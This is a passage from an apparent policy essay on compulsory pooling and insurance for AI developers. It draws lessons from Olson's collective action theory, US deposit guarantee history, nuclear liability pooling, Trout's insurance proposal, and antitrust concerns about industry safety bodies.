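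The smallest firms can't lose more than they own, so any liability cover above that amount protects victims rather than the owners. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Google or Microsoft could pay that from their own assets. Mid-sized firms have the strongest reason to want cover, because they own enough to attract lawsuits that could bankrupt them.

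Business customers can't easily judge how risky a complicated AI system is, so a careful but little-known developer gains from having an inspector's certificate. Compulsion weakens this benefit because every competitor gets the same certificate. The certificate then shows only that a firm has met the minimum, so a firm that does much more needs another way to prove it.

### Why large firms often pay for small ones

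The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the large members of a group tend to pay for benefits that the small ones share. Suppose a safety laboratory would cost $100 million a year and save an industry $300 million. A firm with half the industry's sales would get about half of the saving, or $150 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the whole laboratory. A firm with 5% of sales would get $15 million, so it would not build the laboratory alone. If the large firm builds it, the small one gets its $15 million without contributing.

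Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO in 1966 and found that the larger allies tended to spend a bigger share of their national income on defence. In a group with many members, none of them large, Olson expected nobody to contribute unless the group compelled them to or offered a benefit only members could have. Trade unions, for example, fought for rules that made every worker in a factory join.

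AI development resembles NATO more than a trade union, because a few large members could fund the programme without the small ones. If the three largest firms in the cost example paid the whole $200 million, each would owe only $8.4 million more than under a proportional fee, so they have little financial reason to make the smallest firms pay. They have a stronger reason to require one another to take part. If one of the three left, the proportional fee for each of the other two would rise by $24 million, and they would face a large competitor that no longer waited for test results.

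Olson's argument is about who pays for a shared benefit, and it doesn't cover a small firm whose own models are dangerous. A large developer may be happy to pay a small firm's levy and still insist that somebody test the small firm's models.

### Bank deposit guarantees in eight states

Banks have more experience of compulsory pooling than almost any other industry. A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if too many customers want their money back at once. A deposit guarantee is a promise to repay customers if their bank fails, usually from a fund that all member banks pay into. This is a form of pooled liability, since careful banks pay for the failures of careless ones.

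Eight American states set up funds to guarantee bank deposits after the banking panic of 1907. According to Westerfield's *Methods Of Guaranteeing Deposits*, Oklahoma came first, with a compulsory scheme in 1908. *Guaranty Of Bank Deposits* describes a compulsory scheme in Nebraska and voluntary ones in Kansas and South Dakota, while Texas banks could either join the state's fund or give their depositors another form of security. All eight states gave up their schemes between 1921 and 1930.

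Farming caused much of the trouble. Crop and land prices rose during the First World War and collapsed after 1920, leaving farmers unable to repay their loans. But Calomiris and White (1994) report in *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance* that insured banks did especially badly. They had grown unusually fast during the boom, often with little capital of their own, and those that failed had less left to repay depositors than other failed banks.

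Because of the guarantee, a customer who heard that his bank was making reckless loans had less reason to move his savings to a safer one. He could stay and collect the higher interest that reckless banks tended to offer. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Chung and Richardson (2007) used Federal Reserve records to sort bank closures in the eight states by cause. In typical years under the guarantees, fewer banks closed because of panicking customers and more closed because of bad management.

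The voluntary schemes also suffered from adverse selection. *Regulation and Bank Failures* found that Kansas banks failed most often in the counties with the worst farm distress, and linked failures to membership of the state's scheme. Members could also leave just when the fund needed them, as in Washington, where the scheme ended in 1921 after its largest member failed and the other banks withdrew.

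Compulsion did not prevent this because Oklahoma could compel only banks with state charters. After the guarantee began, many banks with federal charters switched to state ones to join. When the fund later charged its members heavily to pay for failures, many switched back. An AI programme that covered only companies based in one country, or only those above a spending threshold, could lose members in a similar way.

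*The problem with deposit insurance*, a TheMoneyIllusion blog post about research on the history of such insurance, reports that voluntary schemes destabilised banking less than compulsory ones, presumably because they created less moral hazard. Banks outside a voluntary scheme still had to convince customers that they were safe, while a compulsory scheme removed that need for every bank.

Compulsory membership thus dealt with selective joining where the law left banks no way out, but it did not make the members careful. Three older schemes, in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa before the Civil War, did both. Their member banks guaranteed one another's debts and suffered almost no losses. Each scheme had only about 30 banks, which had to give one another substantial support and had broad powers to police each other. Schemes in New York, Vermont and Michigan had many members, limited their liability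 and supervised them poorly, and all three were insolvent by the 1840s.

Calomiris and White attribute much of the difference to the size of the group. A bank that investigates a neighbour bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other member, which may be worthwhile in a group of 30 but not in one of several hundred. An AI body with a dozen members would be small enough for such investigations to be worthwhile, provided that the members could tell a dangerous model from a safe one as well as a banker could recognise a bad loan.

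### Who wanted federal insurance in 1933

The failure of the state schemes didn't discourage small banks. Their supporters in Congress introduced 150 bills for federal deposit insurance between 1886 and 1933. Calomiris and White found that in the 1920s, state-chartered banks failed at a median rate of 4.7% a year in the states whose members of Congress introduced bills, and 1.1% in the others. The sponsors' states also tended to have smaller banks, most of them with a single office.

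Large banks opposed the idea because they expected to pay for it. Every bank, however safe, would pay the same rate on its deposits. The president of the American Bankers Association pointed out that most deposits were in big banks and most losses in small ones, so the scheme would move money from big banks to small ones. Large banks preferred to make banking safer by letting strong banks open branches across the country, since a bank with branches in many places can survive a bad harvest in one. Small banks feared that these branches would put them out of business.

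Economides, Hubbard and Palia argue in *The Political Economy of Branching Restrictions and Deposit Insurance* that politicians adopted deposit insurance and limits on branches to protect small banks that could not otherwise compete. The Cato Institute's *Federal Deposit Insurance* likewise reports that small banks lobbied for the insurance law and large ones resisted it. Critics of AI regulation usually make the opposite complaint, that large firms seek rules that hurt small ones. A compulsory scheme can protect either group, depending on how it divides the costs.

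Small banks were losing political influence by 1933, so lobbying alone can't explain why they won. Thousands of banks had failed, many Americans knew someone who had lost savings, and Senate hearings on Wall Street had turned the public against big banks. The bill's champion, Representative Henry Steagall, answered the charge of moral hazard by limiting the deposit guarantee. The first limit of $2,500 per depositor covered 97% of depositors but only 24% of the money, so large depositors still had a reason to avoid reckless banks.

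The law required every member of the Federal Reserve, America's central banking system, to join the new Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and let other banks apply. Many small rural banks had stayed out of the Federal Reserve because complying with its rules cost too much. They would support the subsidised insurance only if they could get it without following those rules.

Some Kansas banks chose to remain uninsured for another 25 years. According to Spong and Regehr (2012), this ended after one of them failed in 1958 and the state required banks to have FDIC insurance or comparable protection for their depositors.

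### Who paid after the failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, both members of the FDIC, collapsed in March 2023. Most deposits at each bank were above the insured limit, by then $250,000. The government feared that panic would spread, so it protected all their depositors, including the uninsured ones. Repaying the uninsured depositors cost the FDIC's fund about $16.3 billion, which the law required the FDIC to recover from banks.

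FDIC (2023) estimated that 114 banking organisations would pay a special assessment, 48 with assets of more than $50 billion and 66 with between $5 billion and $50 billion. The law firm Venable (2023) reported that no organisation with assets below $5 billion would pay. Reorg, a financial news service, reported that nearly all of the cost fell on banks with assets above $50 billion and that Wells Fargo was among those that had objected.

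The charge applied to a bank's uninsured deposits above the first $5 billion. At the original rate of 3.36 hundredths of a percent per quarter, a bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits owed $33.6 million each quarter. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Big banks will pay higher-than-expected deposit insurance fee* complained that the largest banks had not caused the crisis but would have to pay for it. The FDIC answered that large and regional banks had benefited most, because their uninsured customers were the most likely to panic next.

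As in Olson's account, the largest members paid for a benefit that small banks also enjoyed. But the FDIC limited the total charge to the actual loss. In December 2025 it cut the rate for the last quarter to 2.97 hundredths of a percent and promised to credit banks for any overpayment (FDIC, 2025). An AI pool could likewise charge firms according to how much they stood to lose and return what it didn't need.

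### Pooled liability for nuclear accidents

The US nuclear industry has an insurance pool that collects most of its money only after an accident. In the 1950s, utilities refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act requires reactor owners to insure against harm to the public and limits how much they can owe for it. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance.

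Since 1975 the owners of other reactors have had to help pay if an accident exceeds that cover. They now owe at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus up to 5% for legal costs, and pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to roughly $15 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe almost $3.2 billion, spread over seven years, for an accident at another company's plant. If the damage exceeded the pool, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

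This gives every owner a reason to watch the others, but a weak one if accidents are rare. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that used up the whole pool, the expected cost would be $158,000 a year per reactor, which wouldn't pay for many inspections. Owners have much more reason to worry about losing their own reactors to a public backlash.

The timing supports this. Owners were already liable for one another's accidents when the Three Mile Island reactor melted down in 1979. Trout observes that they created INPO, which inspects their plants, and their own insurer only after the meltdown. But owners could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, so the meltdown is a poor test of the effect of today's larger payment. The private insurers covered the Three Mile Island claims, and the owners have never had to pay into the shared layer.

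Premiums paid in advance may do more to change behaviour than payments owed after somebody else's accident, because an owner pays a higher premium this year, whereas the later payment may never come due. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Advance premiums do not guarantee safety, however, since the pool was insuring Three Mile Island when it melted down.

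### Trout's case for compulsory AI insurance

Trout wants governments to require the leading AI developers to insure against certain catastrophes. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund his research.

Trout begins from the claim that developers spend too little on preventing rare disasters. Customers rarely notice this work, and competitors share the benefit without paying for it. He cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measures opinion, which is weaker evidence than spending figures would be. Trout had expected the main problem to be that companies could escape large claims through bankruptcy, but he concluded that competition for customers mattered more.

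Trout also argues that the market won't supply the cover by itself. Ordinary business policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He thinks developers might find no seller for cover above about $500 million.

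The argument also depends on insurance making developers more careful, even though the insurer would now pay for their mistakes. An insurer can inspect companies, refuse to cover those that skip precautions, and pay for safety research. Trout thinks a single specialised insurer would do this best because it would keep the benefit of its work. When several insurers compete, one that teaches a client to be safer may lose that client to a rival with a lower price.

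The mandate he proposes would require only a few developers to carry insurance, of $2 billion or more each, and would forbid the usual exclusions for the named catastrophes. Governments would encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they owned together. If they failed to agree, governments could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. A developer could not use a captive, an insurer it owns alone. This rule would help smaller members most, because if the largest companies insured themselves, the rest would have to find cover in a much smaller market. A jointly owned insurer would also, in effect, make all the developers share the cost of safety research.

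If the price were 10% of the maximum payout, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is 0.7% of a large firm's spending in the cost example and all of a small firm's. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover, in line with their level of activity.

### Can insurers price the risk, and could they pay?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers would struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers could still base prices on simple measures, such as the scale of a company's operations, and refuse cover to any company without particular safeguards. A price that rises with scale would at least discourage careless growth, though it wouldn't reward a company for being safer than another of the same size.

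Nuclear insurance is his best example of pricing without much data. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. When regulators checked the accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer.

Trout also finds that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Engineers in 1981 knew how a reactor core could melt, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, so AI seems closer to terrorism before 2001 than to nuclear power.

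The size of the pool is a more serious problem. A $2 billion policy would cover 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe, and a $20 billion policy would cover only 20%. For this reason, Thomas considers insurers badly suited to covering true catastrophes. A pool like the nuclear industry's would not solve this problem. If twelve developers split $15 billion equally, each would pay $1.25 billion, which is more than six years of a small firm's spending in the cost example. If their shares were proportional to spending, a small firm would owe $29 million and a large one $4.4 billion.

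Trout replies that the insurance is mainly for prevention, and that an insurer doesn't need to cover the whole loss to care about avoiding it. But the size of the policy limits how much the insurer will spend on prevention. Suppose a precaution would halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. It would save society $500 million a year on average, but an insurer liable for $2 billion would save only $10 million. If the precaution cost $50 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. Some other body would need the power to order such precautions.

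Negligence law could make this problem worse, because courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer could then reduce its claims by keeping the common standard low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

### Do large firms want to raise rivals' costs?

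The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a large firm's cost per unit and $2 to a small firm's. If the small firms have to charge more and the market price rises by 50 cents, the large firm earns 40 cents more per unit. If the price rises by only 5 cents, it loses 5 cents per unit. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable from the start, even if the rivals stay in the market, whereas a company that cuts prices to ruin a rival must lose money first and hope to recover it later.

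Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked for this effect in *Predation through Regulation* (1987), a study of workplace safety and pollution rules in American manufacturing. Their estimates suggest that profits and wages rose in some industries with large, unionised firms in the north, because the rules burdened small firms and southern competitors more heavily. The study compared whole industries, and it can't establish that the firms that gained supported the rules for this reason. But it gives the theory some evidence, since some firms seem to have gained more than they spent on compliance.

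In AI, the smallest firms may be too small for the strategy to be profitable. The five small developers in the cost example account for $1 billion of the industry's $103 billion of spending. If their share of sales were the same and all five closed, each large developer would gain about $290 million in sales. If a quarter of that were profit, it would earn an extra $74 million a year, barely more than the $68 million the programme costs it. A large developer would gain more from burdening the medium firms, or from stopping a small one that might otherwise become a serious competitor.

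Thomas answers the charge by arguing that compliance costs little compared with computing. He adds that would-be competitors and their investors could object to an unfair rule during public comment, before it took effect. The computing argument is sound for a company that wants to match the leaders today, but weaker for one that wants to build a slightly less capable model cheaply. A $10 million compliance cost adds 7% to a training run that costs $140 million. If the cost of computing for the same model halved every year, the run would cost $35 million after two years and compliance would add 29%. The barrier would grow as the technology got cheaper, unless the programme raised its threshold or cut its costs.

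The companies' behaviour only partly fits the theory. Meta and Nvidia are large enough to benefit from rules that hurt small firms, yet both oppose a common standards body. OpenAI opposed a safety bill in 2024 that would have burdened its smaller competitors too. Large firms evidently disagree about whether such rules would help them. A regulator can ask whether a given rule reduces the risk enough to justify its cost to the smallest firm that must follow it, without settling the companies' motives.

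### Coordinating on safety, or on prices and pace

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on matters such as prices, and a body where they meet to discuss safety gives them opportunities to do so. American courts have not accepted safety as a general excuse for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous.

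Companies have also used a safety body to keep out a better or cheaper product. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the standard American code for electrical wiring, was about to approve plastic pipes for carrying cables. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could not escape antitrust law by calling this an attempt to influence legislation, even though many governments adopt the code as law. Large AI developers could similarly pack a committee with their supporters and have it write a test that open models would always fail.

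Agreements about pace are harder to judge. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's main carmakers of agreeing, through their trade association, to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it. AI developers who agreed to delay new models would say that their delay, by contrast, improved safety, but they would also save on training costs and sell their existing models for longer without competition from better ones. Customers would lose out from the delay whether or not it made anyone safer.

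Trout expects a compulsory insurer approved by the government to be protected from antitrust suits, much as a body set up by statute would be. But government supervision doesn't guarantee that the members will use that protection to improve safety. Until May 1975, for example, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged their customers fixed commissions. The Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to these commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. Members began to compete on commissions only when the SEC and Congress ended the fixed rates.

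A law on AI could therefore limit the protection to named activities, such as running common tests, exchanging incident reports and setting minimum safeguards. It could forbid members from discussing prices, customers or planned release dates. If the danger seemed to justify a slowdown, the supervising agency could order one itself, for a fixed period and with published reasons. The developers could give evidence but would not decide how long the slowdown lasted.
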